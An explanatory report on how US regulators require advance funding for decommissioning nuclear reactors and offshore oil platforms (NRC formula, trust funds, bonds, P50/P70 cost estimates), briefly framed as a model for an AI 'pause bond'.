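# Financial assurance for decommissioning nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and what it offers an AI pause bond

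## Why regulators make operators fund shutdown in advance

Decommissioning means taking a facility out of service and cleaning it up or removing it. For nuclear reactors and offshore oil platforms, most of the cost comes after the facility has stopped earning money. Regulators in the United States and several other countries therefore require owners to show, years ahead, that the money will be available. Financial assurance is the usual name for money, or another party's enforceable promise of money, that a regulator requires in advance to cover a future obligation.

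In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and oversees the funds for closing them. For offshore platforms, the Interior Department long divided this work between two bureaus it created after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) set and held financial assurance, while the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) estimated costs and ordered decommissioning. In July 2026, the Interior Secretary signed an order combining them in a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The existing rules and most of the evidence about them predate the merger, so the old names are still useful.

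The sums are large. The trust funds of the 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, according to *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (Kock, 2026), a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners. The estimated cost of decommissioning all active offshore facilities is $35 billion to $41 billion, according to Mondaq's *Move To Cut Red Tape For Offshore Oil And Gas Industry* (2026).

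Under an AI pause bond, a developer would post security against a promise to stop specified training or deployment when a stated condition is met. As with decommissioning, the question is how to make the promise believable, since the developer would make it before stopping became expensive and have to keep it afterward.

### Closing a reactor

The NRC defines "decommissioning" as safely removing a site from service and reducing the leftover radioactivity enough for the agency to end the license and release the property, with or without restrictions on its use. Kock notes that this covers only radiological work. It excludes tearing down an uncontaminated office block, for example, though the owner may well have to pay for that too.

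The NRC's *Backgrounder on Decommissioning Nuclear Power Plants* describes the steps an owner must take after closing a plant for good. Within 30 days, the owner certifies to the NRC that operations have ended. After workers remove the fuel from the reactor vessel, the owner sends a second certification, which gives up its authority to run the reactor. Within two years of the first certification, the owner must submit a report with a decommissioning plan, a schedule and a cost estimate. Ninety days after the NRC receives that report, the owner may start removing the reactor vessel, steam generators, large pipes and pumps.

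The owner of a closed nuclear plant may also delay dismantling it. Under the NRC's DECON strategy, dismantling begins soon after closure. Under SAFSTOR, the owner maintains and monitors the plant while the radioactivity decays, and dismantles it later. Owners can combine the two, and the choice may depend on whether a disposal site will take the waste. The owner must finish within 60 years of the end of operations, unless public health and safety require an extension. Even then, the spent fuel often stays on site because the federal government never built its planned underground repository. The owner must then keep guarding and insuring a small licensed storage site.

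From the day of the second certification, the reactor has no electricity to sell, but the spending may go on for decades. An owner that chose SAFSTOR for a plant closing this year could still be decommissioning it in 2086 without missing its deadline. Few companies can say with confidence who will own them by then, or whether they will exist. The NRC first required decommissioning funds from its licensees in 1988, and in 2011 it tightened the rules to reduce the number of what it calls legacy sites. Kock defines a legacy site as a facility in decommissioning, with complex problems, whose owner cannot complete the work for technical or financial reasons.

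### Clearing an offshore platform

Decommissioning an offshore platform is physically simpler than decommissioning a nuclear plant, but the operator's duty is broader. Once facilities are "no longer useful for operations", the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to permanently plug all wells, remove the platforms, decommission the pipelines and clear the seafloor of whatever its operations put there.

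*Decommissioning 101*, a guide from the law firm Pillsbury, lists the steps for plugging a well: filling it with fluid, pulling out the equipment inside, cleaning the bore, and setting plugs at the bottom, in the gaps around the steel casing and near the surface. According to *Decommissioning Offshore Platforms*, an archived BSEE page, crews removing a platform usually take the topside, the part above the water, to shore for recycling or reuse. They cut the supporting structure about 15 feet below the seabed and bring that ashore as well.

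Instead of removing and scrapping a structure, a company may get permission to clean it and leave it in the sea as an artificial reef, and a state government then takes over title and liability. Legal 500's *Federal Fisheries Executive Order Calls For Creation Of Fast-Track Platform Reef-in-Place Program* (2026) reports that this cuts the cost of removal roughly in half. In BSEE's example, a structure that would cost $800,000 to remove and scrap costs $400,000 to turn into a reef, and the company donates half of the saving to the state. An executive order of September 2026 directs the Interior Department to make such conversions easier.

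World Oil (2015) notes that companies know from the day they sign a lease that they must plug their wells and remove their structures within a year of its expiry. The legal chapter *What Goes Up Must Come Down* attributes this duty to the environmental effects of abandoned equipment, the danger that storms will topple it, and the risk of oil and gas escaping. Delay can also multiply the cost. After the Gulf hurricanes of 2005 to 2008, toppled platforms cost 10 to 15 times as much to decommission as undamaged ones, according to World Oil. Yet an operator has the least money to spare for prompt removal when it falls due, because a depleted field no longer brings in revenue.

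The Code of Federal Regulations section *Who must meet the decommissioning obligations in this subpart?* makes current lessees, owners of operating rights and their predecessors "jointly and severally liable" for decommissioning, so the government can make any one of them meet the whole obligation without first working out each party's share. Predecessors are former owners, and they are liable only for obligations that accrued before they sold. If three companies have held a lease and two are bankrupt, the third may have to pay for everything that accrued before it sold, but not for a platform that a later owner installs.

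### The judgment-proof problem

The standard explanation of why a legal duty to clean up is not enough comes from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment proof when it cannot pay in full what it legally owes. Shavell observed that this affects behavior long before any court is involved. Someone with $30,000 in assets has no more reason to avoid a liability of $100,000 than one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most he can lose.

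Suppose a company has $50 million in assets and a platform that will cost $200 million to remove. If the company does nothing and fails, its shareholders lose $50 million and somebody else must pay the remaining $150 million. Suppose also that $10 million of maintenance today would cut the removal bill to $140 million. An owner who expected to pay the whole bill would spend the money. These shareholders have no reason to, because the company fails either way and they could take the $10 million as a dividend instead.

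The same limit also distorts the decision to build. If the platform pays its owners $120 million over its life, before any cleanup, and they lose the company's $50 million at the end, they still come out $70 million ahead. Yet the project loses $80 million once the full cleanup cost is counted. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because its penalty cannot exceed those assets.

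Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss if one happens. Society does best when the injurer minimizes *x + p(x)L*, which means spending on care until the last dollar reduces expected losses by one dollar. But a risk-neutral injurer whose assets *y* are less than *L* minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. With assets of $50 million and a possible loss of $200 million, the injurer stops spending when the last dollar of care still prevents four dollars of expected loss. Shavell also proves that when liability does not depend on fault, an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all.

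Shavell was writing about accidents, which may never happen, whereas decommissioning is certain and only its date and cost are in doubt. The cap on what the owner can lose works in the same way. If anything, the certainty makes the problem worse. Shavell takes the injurer's assets as given, but the owner of an aging platform can see the end approaching and has years to pay its assets out. Shavell also found the problem milder under a negligence rule, where taking proper care removes liability, but an owner can meet a decommissioning duty only by doing the work.

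Shavell's analysis also explains why regulators have to make coverage compulsory. In his example, seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage would cover losses that the buyer would never have borne. For the company with the platform, the share is three-quarters. A firm in that position has little motive to buy full coverage voluntarily, and a risk-neutral firm has none.

Requiring operators to fund shutdown in advance shuts some firms out. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such requirements may keep parties with few assets from activities they ought to be free to pursue. This objection is strong for rare accidents, where a firm might easily afford the expected loss but have far too little to cover the worst one. It is weaker for decommissioning, where the bill is certain, because a company that can never raise $200 million for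 a $200 million bill cannot afford the expected cost either. The objection still applies to timing, since a company might be unable to pay on the first day but well able to pay out of thirty years of income.

### The instruments

Before the NRC had a funding rule, Burns, Henderson and Pollard (1982) classified the options by whether an owner raises the money before start-up, over the plant's working life, or when decommissioning begins. Without regulation, a firm would wait until decommissioning begins. The NRC's current regulation on reactor funding, *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, accepts the first two options, along with several kinds of promises by other parties to pay.

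Prepayment is the simplest method. Before operation starts, the owner deposits enough to cover the whole expected cost in an account it does not control. An external sinking fund, the NRC's term for a fund built up by instalments, works the same way except that the owner pays in periodically while the plant runs. For reactors, the account is normally a decommissioning trust fund. About 70 percent of licensees had permission to build up their money over the plant's life when the NRC last updated its backgrounder, in October 2022. Keeping the fund external matters because it protects the money from the utility's creditors. Burns and colleagues also described funds that a utility would keep on its own books, mixed with its other assets, which creditors could claim if the utility failed, just when the money was most needed for decommissioning.

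The other instruments back the operator's obligation with another company's promise instead of money set aside. A surety bond is a surety company's promise to pay or perform, up to a fixed sum, if the operator does not. The operator is called the principal, and the government, to which it owes the work, is the obligee. A letter of credit is a bank's commitment to pay up to a stated amount when the beneficiary presents a demand that meets the letter's terms. With insurance, the operator pays premiums and an insurer covers the cost within the policy's limits. A parent guarantee is a promise by the company that owns the operator to meet the obligation itself, and the NRC accepts one only if the parent passes a financial test.

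The basic instrument offshore is a bond. Bracewell's *BOEM Proposes To Loosen Supplemental Financial Assurance Requirements* (2026) distinguishes the base bond, whose amount is generally fixed by regulation, from supplemental financial assurance, which BOEM may also require when it doubts that a company can meet its obligations. BOEM proposed in March 2026 to replace its 2024 rule on supplemental assurance, and comments closed on May 15, according to BOEM's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*.

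### Paying for the work and deterring default

Financial security can provide money for someone else to do the decommissioning, and it can give the operator something to lose by not doing the work itself. Discussions of bonding often treat these two functions as one, which does little harm when a platform is fully bonded, but an instrument can perform one well and the other badly.

Shavell distinguishes the weak incentives of injurers to take care from the inadequate compensation of victims, and shows that insurance can solve the second problem while worsening the first. He imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant. The victims of an accident could then collect, but the utility would no longer have its own $200 million at risk, and it might skip safety inspections or staff training that the insurer cannot observe. In his model, a fully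 insured party takes no care at all if its insurer cannot observe what it does.

A stake can also be too small. Suppose the operator of the $200 million platform has posted a $20 million deposit, and the government can reach nothing else. Walking away costs the operator $20 million and doing the work costs it $200 million, so it walks away, and the deposit pays for only a tenth of the job. A stake must be worth at least what the operator gains by defaulting if it is to deter default, and it must cover the cost of the work, whoever does it, if it is to pay for performance. For a platform these two amounts are nearly the same, because a defaulting operator saves the cost of the work and a contractor can plug the wells as well as the operator can. The amounts may differ for other kinds of promises.

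A trust fund mainly secures payment for shutdown and does less to deter default, because the operator has already handed over the money and does not lose it again by defaulting. If the fund is full, though, the operator also has little to gain by defaulting. A surety bond puts the operator's own money at risk only to the extent that the surety has taken collateral beforehand or can recover its payment afterward. Parent guarantees, and liability that reaches former owners, put another company's assets at stake. Shavell expected this to reduce risk to the degree that the other company can control what the injurer does. A parent company usually can, but a company that sold its lease ten years ago has very little say in how the new owner runs the platform, even though its assets are still at stake.

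## How the cost of a future shutdown is estimated

A regulator that wants money set aside for a shutdown must first decide how much, often decades before the work begins. The NRC uses a formula that sets a minimum amount for every power reactor. BSEE instead based its estimates on what companies had spent on earlier offshore decommissioning, and published several figures for each facility, all with different probabilities of covering the cost.

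### The NRC formula

The formula begins with a base amount in January 1986 dollars, which depends on the type of reactor and its thermal power. Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, measured in megawatts-thermal (MWt), and it is roughly three times the electricity the plant sells. In a pressurized-water reactor, the water that cools the fuel stays in a closed loop. In a boiling-water reactor, that water turns to steam and drives the turbine, so the turbine becomes contaminated too and the plant costs more to decommission. Section 50.75(c) of the NRC's regulations gives these base amounts, where *P* is thermal power:

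| Thermal power | Pressurized-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 MWt or more | $105 million | $135 million |
| 1,200 to 3,400 MWt | $(75 + 0.0088*P*) million | $(104 + 0.009*P*) million |
| Below 1,200 MWt | $85.6 million (as if *P* were 1,200) | $114.8 million (as if *P* were 1,200) |

The base amount rises slowly with a reactor's power. A 1,200 MWt pressurized-water reactor has about a third of the power of a 3,400 MWt one, but its base amount is more than four-fifths as large.

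The owner then multiplies the base amount by an adjustment factor of at least

0.65*L* + 0.13*E* + 0.22*B*

Here *L*, *E* and *B* are current costs divided by those of January 1986. *L* is for labor, and also stands in for materials and services. *E* is for energy, including the fuel used to transport waste. *B* is for burying low-level radioactive waste, such as contaminated pipes, concrete and protective clothing. The whole factor equaled one in January 1986.

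Short and Toyooka's *Report on Waste Burial Charges* traces the weights to engineering studies that Pacific Northwest Laboratory did in 1978 and 1980 for one reference pressurized-water reactor and one reference boiling-water reactor. In 1986 dollars, with a 25 percent allowance for contingencies, the estimated cost was $103.5 million for the pressurized-water reactor and $133.3 million for the boiling-water reactor. Labor, materials and services made up 64 percent of the first estimate and 66 percent of the second, energy and transport 14 and 12 percent, and burial 22 percent of both. The NRC averaged the two sets of shares and applied the averages to every reactor.

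Owners must update the amount every year. They may provide more than the formula requires but not less, so an owner cannot reduce its obligation by commissioning an optimistic estimate.

### A worked example

Take a pressurized-water reactor of 3,400 MWt in Texas that sends all its waste to the disposal site in that state. Its base amount is $105 million. By early 2024, labor in the South cost 3.20 times what it had in January 1986, according to the federal employment cost index. Industrial electricity cost 2.63 times as much and fuel oil 4.40 times as much. With weights of 0.58 and 0.42, these give an energy factor of 3.373. Burial at the Texas site cost 6.650 times the 1986 figure. The adjustment factor is therefore

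(0.65 × 3.20) + (0.13 × 3.373) + (0.22 × 6.650) = 3.98

and the minimum amount is $105 million × 3.98, or about $418 million.

These values come from the draft of the report's 20th revision. The final version (Short and Toyooka, 2025), which the NRC issued in February 2025 (NRC, 2025), has the same percentage changes in burial costs since 2022.

To find *B*, Short and Toyooka take the reference reactor's list of waste and price each item at a disposal site's current charges. The answer depends heavily on the site, and agreements between states restrict which sites a plant can use. If labor and energy stay at the values in the Texas example, the same reactor's minimum varies as follows:

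| Where the waste goes | Burial factor *B* | Minimum amount |
|---|---|---|
| Texas only | 6.650 | $418 million |
| Utah and Texas, from a state with no regional site | 12.405 | $551 million |
| South Carolina and Utah | 12.813 | $560 million |
| Washington State only | 13.260 | $571 million |
| South Carolina only | 39.197 | $1,170 million |

Owners decide which of the available scenarios best fits their plant. In the reports they filed in 2023, no owner of a pressurized-water reactor used the figure for burying all the waste in South Carolina. The owners of 71 of the 93 operating reactors used the figure for states with no regional site. Under that scenario, burial now accounts for 52 percent of the minimum amount in the example, up from 22 percent in 1986.

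The formula uses engineers' estimates from around 1980 of how much waste owners would bury, even though burial has become about twelve times as expensive for most owners. Owners have looked for cheaper ways to dispose of the waste, and since 2000 the NRC has let some of them send hundreds of thousands of cubic feet of slightly radioactive concrete and debris to hazardous-waste landfills and, in a few cases, to municipal ones. The Utah prices also leave out volume discounts, which Short and Toyooka say can be substantial. For both reasons, the formula probably overstates the cost of burial.

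It also ties the minimum to the prices of a few disposal companies, so an owner's legal minimum can fall without any change to its plant. Between 2022 and 2024, the cost of burying a pressurized-water reactor's waste at the Washington site rose by 32 percent, while the Utah operator cut most of its rates by about 13.5 percent. The NRC expected minimum amounts to be lower on average than in 2023, mainly because of cheaper disposal in Utah and Texas, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC report updates decommissioning cost guidance* (2025).

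### What the minimum leaves out

The minimum covers only what the NRC counts as decommissioning, which excludes storing the spent fuel, demolishing uncontaminated buildings and restoring the site. Short and Toyooka also assume that owners dispose of waste from day-to-day operation as they go, and pay for it from operating funds. Some plants without a regional disposal site may have to store that waste instead. They may have a lot of it after more than 40 years of operation, and the formula includes no money for its disposal. Short and Toyooka don't expect the formula to apply directly to small modular reactors and other new designs, because it is based on estimates for large water-cooled plants.

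A site-specific cost estimate is an engineering estimate of what decommissioning one plant will cost, and it can include items that the formula omits. Owners may base their financial assurance on one if it is at least the formula amount, but in 2023 they did so for only four of the 93 operating reactors. About five years before a plant's expected closure, every owner must send the NRC a preliminary cost estimate that covers the main factors that could change the cost. By then, the owner has few years of income from the plant left to make up a shortfall.

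Callan (2025), an investment adviser to the decommissioning funds, found that site-specific estimates totaled over $65 billion in 2024, compared with $33 billion under the NRC formula. These totals must cover only part of the fleet, because the formula's minimum amounts would add up to around $40 billion even if every operating reactor were of the smallest and cheapest kind it covers.

Callan's figures show that an owner can satisfy the NRC's minimum with about half of what its own engineers expect the whole job to cost. Some of the difference probably comes from spent fuel and site restoration, which the formula was not meant to cover, so the figures don't show that it misses half the cost of radiological work. Both totals are forecasts, so comparing them cannot show which is closer to what owners will eventually pay.

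An estimate made decades ahead also depends on how fast prices will rise. When the NRC updated its estimate for immediately dismantling a reference plant, its analysts first kept the methods, staffing and waste volumes of 1993 and changed only prices. This raised the estimate from $133.3 million in 1993 dollars to $271.1 million in 2010 dollars, or about 4.3 percent a year. Callan found that owners' forecasts used a median rate of 2.89 percent. At that rate, a job that costs $600 million today would cost $1.4 billion in thirty years, compared with $2.1 billion at 4.3 percent.

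### From reported offshore costs to P50, P70 and P90

Before 2020, BSEE used an algorithm to produce a single cost figure for each offshore facility in the Gulf, with no indication of how far the final cost might differ. Others in government and the industry criticized these estimates. According to BOEM's (2026) proposed rule, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2015 that inaccurate data and limited data systems made it hard for the Interior Department to determine what decommissioning would cost. OE Digital's *NOIA seeks P&A, decom cost estimates from BSEE* reports that the National Ocean Industries Association, a trade group, complained that BSEE's estimates for the shallow Gulf had more than doubled in four months with little explanation, while actual costs had fallen sharply.

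Since 2016 BSEE has collected data on what operators spend on decommissioning. In 2020 it used this data to replace the single figure, where it could, with three. BSEE estimates that the P50 figure has a 50 percent chance of covering the full cost of decommissioning a facility, the P70 figure a 70 percent chance, and the P90 figure a 90 percent chance.

Such figures can be calculated from past spending. Suppose companies have plugged ten similar wells, at costs of $0.4, $0.5, $0.5, $0.6, $0.6, $0.7, $0.8, $1.0, $1.4 and $2.5 million. Five of the wells cost $0.6 million or less, so P50 is $0.6 million. Likewise, P70 is $0.8 million and P90 is $1.4 million. The average is $0.9 million, which is higher than both P50 and P70, because the $2.5 million well raises it and no well can be cheap enough to offset that.

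It is harder to tell how BSEE does this with real data, because the bureau publishes neither the statistics it has collected nor its methods, according to Kaiser (2022) in *New research illuminates P&A cost trends in the shallow-water GoM*. His own research put the average cost of plugging and abandoning (P&A) a completed well in shallow water at $500,000 to $900,000.

Some facilities still have only a single cost estimate. The trade magazine Offshore's *Review of analytical models can help operators properly determine well P&A costs* infers that BSEE gives three estimates where it has enough comparable jobs, and one where the jobs are too few, too varied or too specialized. If so, the facilities without a range may well be the ones whose costs are hardest to predict.

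Outsiders have tried to infer BSEE's method from its published estimates. BSEE estimated that removing 29 fixed platforms in 122 to 200 meters of water would cost $149 million, an average of $5.1 million each. *Models describe BSEE deepwater decommissioning cost estimates*, published in *Offshore*, reproduces these estimates well by multiplying the depth in meters by $32,402. Depth alone accounts for 89 percent of the variation in the estimates (R² = 0.89). By that rule, the estimate for a platform in 150 meters of water would be about $4.9 million. The close fit helps explain how BSEE arrives at its estimates, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate.

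For the figures, BOEM refers readers to a BSEE research project with the same title as ICF International's *Decommissioning Methodology and Cost Evaluation* (2023). According to a notice in the ICF study, BSEE would not have it peer reviewed because the results did not count as "influential". BOEM nevertheless relied on BSEE's P-values in its 2024 rule to decide how much security companies must post.

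### What the $35 billion and $41 billion totals mean

The low end of BOEM's $35 billion to $41 billion estimate for routine offshore decommissioning uses P50 figures, and the high end uses P70 figures. Adding up these figures for thousands of separate facilities does not produce totals with a 50 and a 70 percent chance of covering the total cost.

In the ten-well example, the P50 figures add up to $6 million and the P70 figures to $8 million, but the wells cost $9 million. A sum of P50 figures will usually be less than the total cost when a few jobs run far over and none can run equally far under. Adding more wells does not remove the shortfall, because the total then gets closer to the number of wells multiplied by the average cost, which is higher than the P50 figure.

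Real decommissioning costs seem to have this shape. The trade magazine E&P compared the estimated and actual costs of offshore abandonment work. The median result was within 10 percent of the estimate in all cases, so the estimators predicted ordinary jobs well. But the results were skewed toward overruns, which the magazine said is also true of construction in general, where more things can raise a cost than lower it. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that $35 billion, even as a middle estimate, is more likely to be too low than too high.

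The $6 billion difference between the two totals also understates the uncertainty. According to BSEE's *Decommissioning Cost Estimates Online Query*, a lease's total is the sum of its single-figure estimates and its P50, P70 or P90 figures. The single-figure estimates are therefore the same in both national totals, however uncertain they are. Because the totals are for routine work, they presumably include nothing for platforms knocked over by hurricanes.

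### The dispute over P50 and P70

BOEM's 2024 rule based supplemental financial assurance on BSEE's P70 estimate, or on BSEE's single estimate where it had only one. BOEM's proposed replacement would use P50 instead, which would reduce the amount a company must post once BOEM has decided to require supplemental assurance.

BOEM cites numerous comments, mostly from small independent operators, saying that P50 was closest to the companies' own estimates of their asset retirement obligations, the future removal costs they record in their accounts. This agreement is some evidence that BSEE's P50 figures are realistic, although these companies would also benefit from a lower requirement. But it has little bearing on how much security to hold. A P50 figure suits company accounts, which need a fair estimate of a typical outcome, but security has to cover the actual cost, which by definition is as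 likely as not to exceed P50.

The percentages also don't show how large the shortfall would be. Suppose a different company owns each of the ten wells in the example, and all ten default. The government could not use money left over from one company's cheap well to pay for another company's expensive one. With P50 security, it would be short on five wells, by $3.4 million in total. With P70, it would be short on three, by $2.5 million. Even P90 would leave it $1.1 million short on the most expensive well. Moving from P50 to P70 helps, but most of the loss comes from a few very expensive jobs that neither figure covers.

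BOEM's other main argument is that P50 would leave companies with more capital for exploration and production, and that the resulting income would make them less likely to go bankrupt. Security costs money, and requiring too much of it could push a weak company into the default it is meant to guard against. But new wells and platforms add to the eventual cleanup bill, and the income depends on finding oil and on the oil price. BOEM also points out that the P-value affects only the amount of security, and that the company still owes the full actual cost of the work. That is a good answer if the company is solvent, but if it is insolvent, the obligation helps only if a former owner can pay.

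P50, and perhaps P70, may be too low for another reason. BSEE's data come from companies that did their own decommissioning, but the government needs the security when a company has failed and someone else must do the work. In a comment on the use of industry costs, Smith (2024) cited two studies of platforms in California's state waters. For those platforms, consultants who assumed that third parties would do the work, as they would after a bankruptcy, estimated costs two to three times as high as the operators did.

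The gap may be smaller in the Gulf, because BSEE uses actual spending, whereas the operators' figures in California were forecasts. But even if hiring outsiders just doubled the cost of each well in the example, the P70 figure of $0.8 million would cover only one of the ten wells.

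## How a nuclear decommissioning trust fund is built up

Most reactor owners pay into a decommissioning trust fund while the plant runs and rely on investment earnings to cover much of the remaining cost. The fund will be large enough at closure only if the payments continue, the investments do reasonably well, and someone notices any shortfall in time to correct it.

### Who pays

When the NRC wrote its 1988 rules, it expected electricity customers to pay for decommissioning. A state public utility commission or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) set private utilities' rates and generally let them recover their reasonable costs, including decommissioning. Publicly owned utilities set their own rates. The utility collected the money through its bills and paid it into the trust. The NRC's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Decommissioning Nuclear Power Reactors* (1998) explains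 that this oversight was why the agency believed owners would keep paying in for decades.

Deregulation weakened that reason in the 1990s, when states began preparing to let power companies compete on price. A competing company cannot simply add the cost of decommissioning to its price if rivals sell electricity for less, and it may go out of business before the fund is full. NRC (1997) therefore proposed that owners without regulated rates or another guaranteed source of income should provide assurance for the full estimated cost.

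The 1998 rule adopted this approach. An owner may rely on gradual payments alone if regulated rates will recover the whole estimated cost, or if the money comes from a "non-bypassable charge". A government requires customers to pay this charge toward decommissioning, for example as a fee for using the local power lines. Other owners must already have enough in the fund or cover the difference another way, such as with a guarantee.

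One commenter called this unfair, because owners had always expected to save gradually and some might not survive having to provide the whole amount at once. The NRC accepted that the rule could close some reactors early, but thought this very unlikely, since many state commissions already planned to keep collecting the money from customers. It added that some competing owners might fail for unrelated reasons, so it was more important to have the assurance in place beforehand.

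The NRC also considered letting these owners fill their funds faster, perhaps over ten years. It decided against this partly because the public would have less protection until the fund was full. A plant with less than ten years left would not pay in any faster, even though it had lost its regulated income. The agency also objected that present customers would pay for decommissioning while future customers used the electricity. That objection is weaker for a competing generator, which must sell at the market price however much it pays into its fund.

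Another proposal would have required state commissions to certify that they would let owners collect enough for decommissioning. The commissions opposed it, saying that a current commission could not bind a future one. A commenter also suggested a government-managed insurance plan. The NRC replied that members of an insurance pool could save too little and leave their competitors to pay, and that the riskiest owners would be the most eager to join.

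The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, argued that it needed no separate assurance because federal law already required it to charge enough to cover decommissioning. The NRC answered that financial assurance is meant as a backup in case a company's own finances fail. TVA could set its own rates, but customers might not be willing to pay them, and the federal government did not guarantee its debts.

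The 1998 rule lets an owner count a long-term contract to sell electricity as financial assurance if the buyers promise to pay for decommissioning whether or not the reactor is running. The NRC had reason to insist on clear terms, because municipal buyers in an earlier case, *Town of Boylston v. FERC*, had successfully challenged an order to pay decommissioning costs under their contracts.

### Who holds the money and what it may buy

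The NRC's regulation requires the account to be in the United States and bars the owner and its affiliates from controlling it. A government agency may hold the account, or an institution may if a government agency regulates and examines its management of such accounts.

Until deregulation, the NRC mostly left the detailed terms of these trusts to the rate regulators. When it proposed to set terms for every owner, utilities objected that this would duplicate existing rules and that no reactor owner had ever lacked the money to finish decommissioning. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2002), applied most of the terms only to owners outside rate regulation.

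For those owners, the trustee may not buy shares or bonds of the owner or of any other company that owns or operates a power reactor. It also may not buy a mutual fund that has at least half its money in such companies or their parents. Index funds are allowed, but the trust may indirectly invest no more than 10 percent of its assets in companies that own nuclear plants. These limits make sense because a serious accident could close several reactors and depress the shares of every nuclear company at the same time.

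The owner may not manage the fund's investments day to day or choose individual investments, unless the fund only tracks a market index. Where no other regulator has set a standard of care, the trustee must invest as a prudent investor would. The owner must give the NRC 30 working days' notice of any important change to the trust agreement and cannot make the change if the NRC objects.

The rules allow trustees to invest heavily in the stock market. Callan found that the funds of all 17 investor-owned utilities for which it had data held shares, with a median allocation of 64 percent. Among the 14 publicly owned utilities with data, only 8 held any shares.

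### How much future growth counts

An owner doesn't need the whole sum in the account today, because it may count some of the growth it expects before closure. The 1998 rule normally let owners assume growth of up to 2 percent a year after inflation. The NRC based this limit on returns from US government debt, which it considered as close to risk-free as possible. Since 1926, long-term government bonds had returned an average of 2.1 percent a year after inflation, and short-term Treasury bills 0.6 percent.

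Some commenters wanted a limit of 3 or 7 percent. An owner that needs $700 million in 20 years and plans no further payments would need $471 million today at 2 percent, $388 million at 3 percent, and $181 million at 7 percent.

An owner may use a higher rate if its rate regulator has specifically authorized one. An owner that relies on the NRC formula may also count part of the fund's earnings during the first seven years after shutdown. An owner with a site-specific estimate may count earnings throughout decommissioning if the estimate describes the period the plant will spend in safe storage.

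Suppose a fund holds $500 million and its owner expects to need $700 million in 20 years, both in today's dollars. At 2 percent real growth, the fund reaches

$500 million × 1.02²⁰ = $743 million

The owner is on course, with $43 million to spare. Suppose a market fall cuts the fund by a quarter on the first day. The remaining $375 million grows to only $557 million, $143 million short of the target. To close the gap, the owner must pay in about $5.9 million at the end of each year.

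A later loss is much harder to repair. If the fund grows at 2 percent until the market falls by a quarter, and at 2 percent afterward, the final gap is the same in every case. But the owner has fewer years in which to fill it:

| When the fund loses 25 percent | Balance after the loss | Years left | Annual payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $375 million | 20 | $5.9 million |
| After 10 years | $457 million | 10 | $13.0 million |
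| After 15 years | $505 million | 5 | $27.4 million |

The owner's options also depend on its legal position. A utility with regulated rates can ask its state commission to add $5.9 million a year to customers' bills. A generator that sells power in a competitive market and loses a quarter of its fund at the start cannot satisfy the NRC with a plan to pay later. It must deposit about $96 million, the amount that would grow to fill the gap, or obtain a guarantee or similar backing.

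A fund can also fall short because the plant closes early. If the same plant shut after ten years with no market loss, its fund would hold about $610 million, which is $90 million less than the owner needs. The NRC then decides case by case how long the owner has to collect the rest.

The 2 percent limit looks secure for now. The NRC's newer rules for commercial reactors, known as Part 53, keep it for reports during decommissioning, according to the eCFR. In July 2026 the NRC proposed more tailored funding requirements for advanced reactors as part of a much larger set of licensing changes. Its chairman expects the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

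### Reporting and correcting a shortfall

The 1998 rule also required owners to report to the NRC on their funds every two years. Reports are due every year once a plant is within five years of closing, or if its owner is involved in a merger or acquisition. Each report gives the required amount, the current balance, the remaining payments, and the assumptions about costs and earnings. The NRC expected this monitoring to justify the staff time it took, since utilities were paying millions of dollars a year into their funds.

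If a report shows a shortfall, the owner must correct it by the time the next report is due, normally two years later. It can pay in more money or provide a guarantee from its parent company. The NRC also accepts growth in the fund as a remedy, so an owner may be able to wait a while for share prices to recover. If the NRC thinks an owner is saving too slowly, it can change the schedule of payments.

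In Kock's February 2026 review (SECY-26-0017), the NRC staff found no shortfalls in the roughly $84 billion held for the 94 operating reactors. The accompanying table, the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees*, gives the figures for each reactor. At the end of 2024, 70 of the 94 had at least the staff's benchmark amount, and another 22 were expected to reach it before decommissioning.

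The table shows how much a young fund depends on future payments. The fund for Vogtle 3, a new reactor in Georgia, held $39 million but was expected to hold $996 million when the reactor closes in 2062. At 2 percent real growth, the money already in the fund would grow to only about $81 million, so nearly all the rest must come from later payments and what they earn.

The remaining two reactors, Perry in Ohio and Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, had projected balances below the benchmark. Perry's was $652 million against $697 million. Beaver Valley 1 was projected to have $415 million in 2036, against a site-specific estimate of $921 million. The staff did not count either as a shortfall, because they also considered how quickly the owner would withdraw the money and what the fund would earn during decommissioning.

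That may be reasonable, but it relies on a long wait. At 2 percent, $415 million takes about 40 years to grow to $921 million, even if the owner spends none of it in the meantime. The finding of no shortfalls also depends on the benchmark, which for nearly all the reactors was only the NRC minimum.

### What share prices do to the funds

Decommissioning funds were unusually well funded at the end of 2024 because the stock market had risen. Callan (2026) found that the funds, including those of 14 closed reactors, grew from $81 billion in 2022 to $100 billion in 2024. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by 58 percent in those two years. The share of estimated decommissioning costs that the funds covered rose from 82.5 percent to 99.6 percent, the highest level since Callan's study began in 2007.

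Owners' payments contributed little to the increase, falling from $371 million in 2022 to $163 million in 2024. If every fund had 64 percent of its money in shares, a 1 percent fall in share prices would cost the funds about $640 million, almost four times what owners paid in during 2024. The average also combines investor-owned utilities, which had 103.7 percent of their estimated costs, with publicly owned ones, which had only 76.4 percent.

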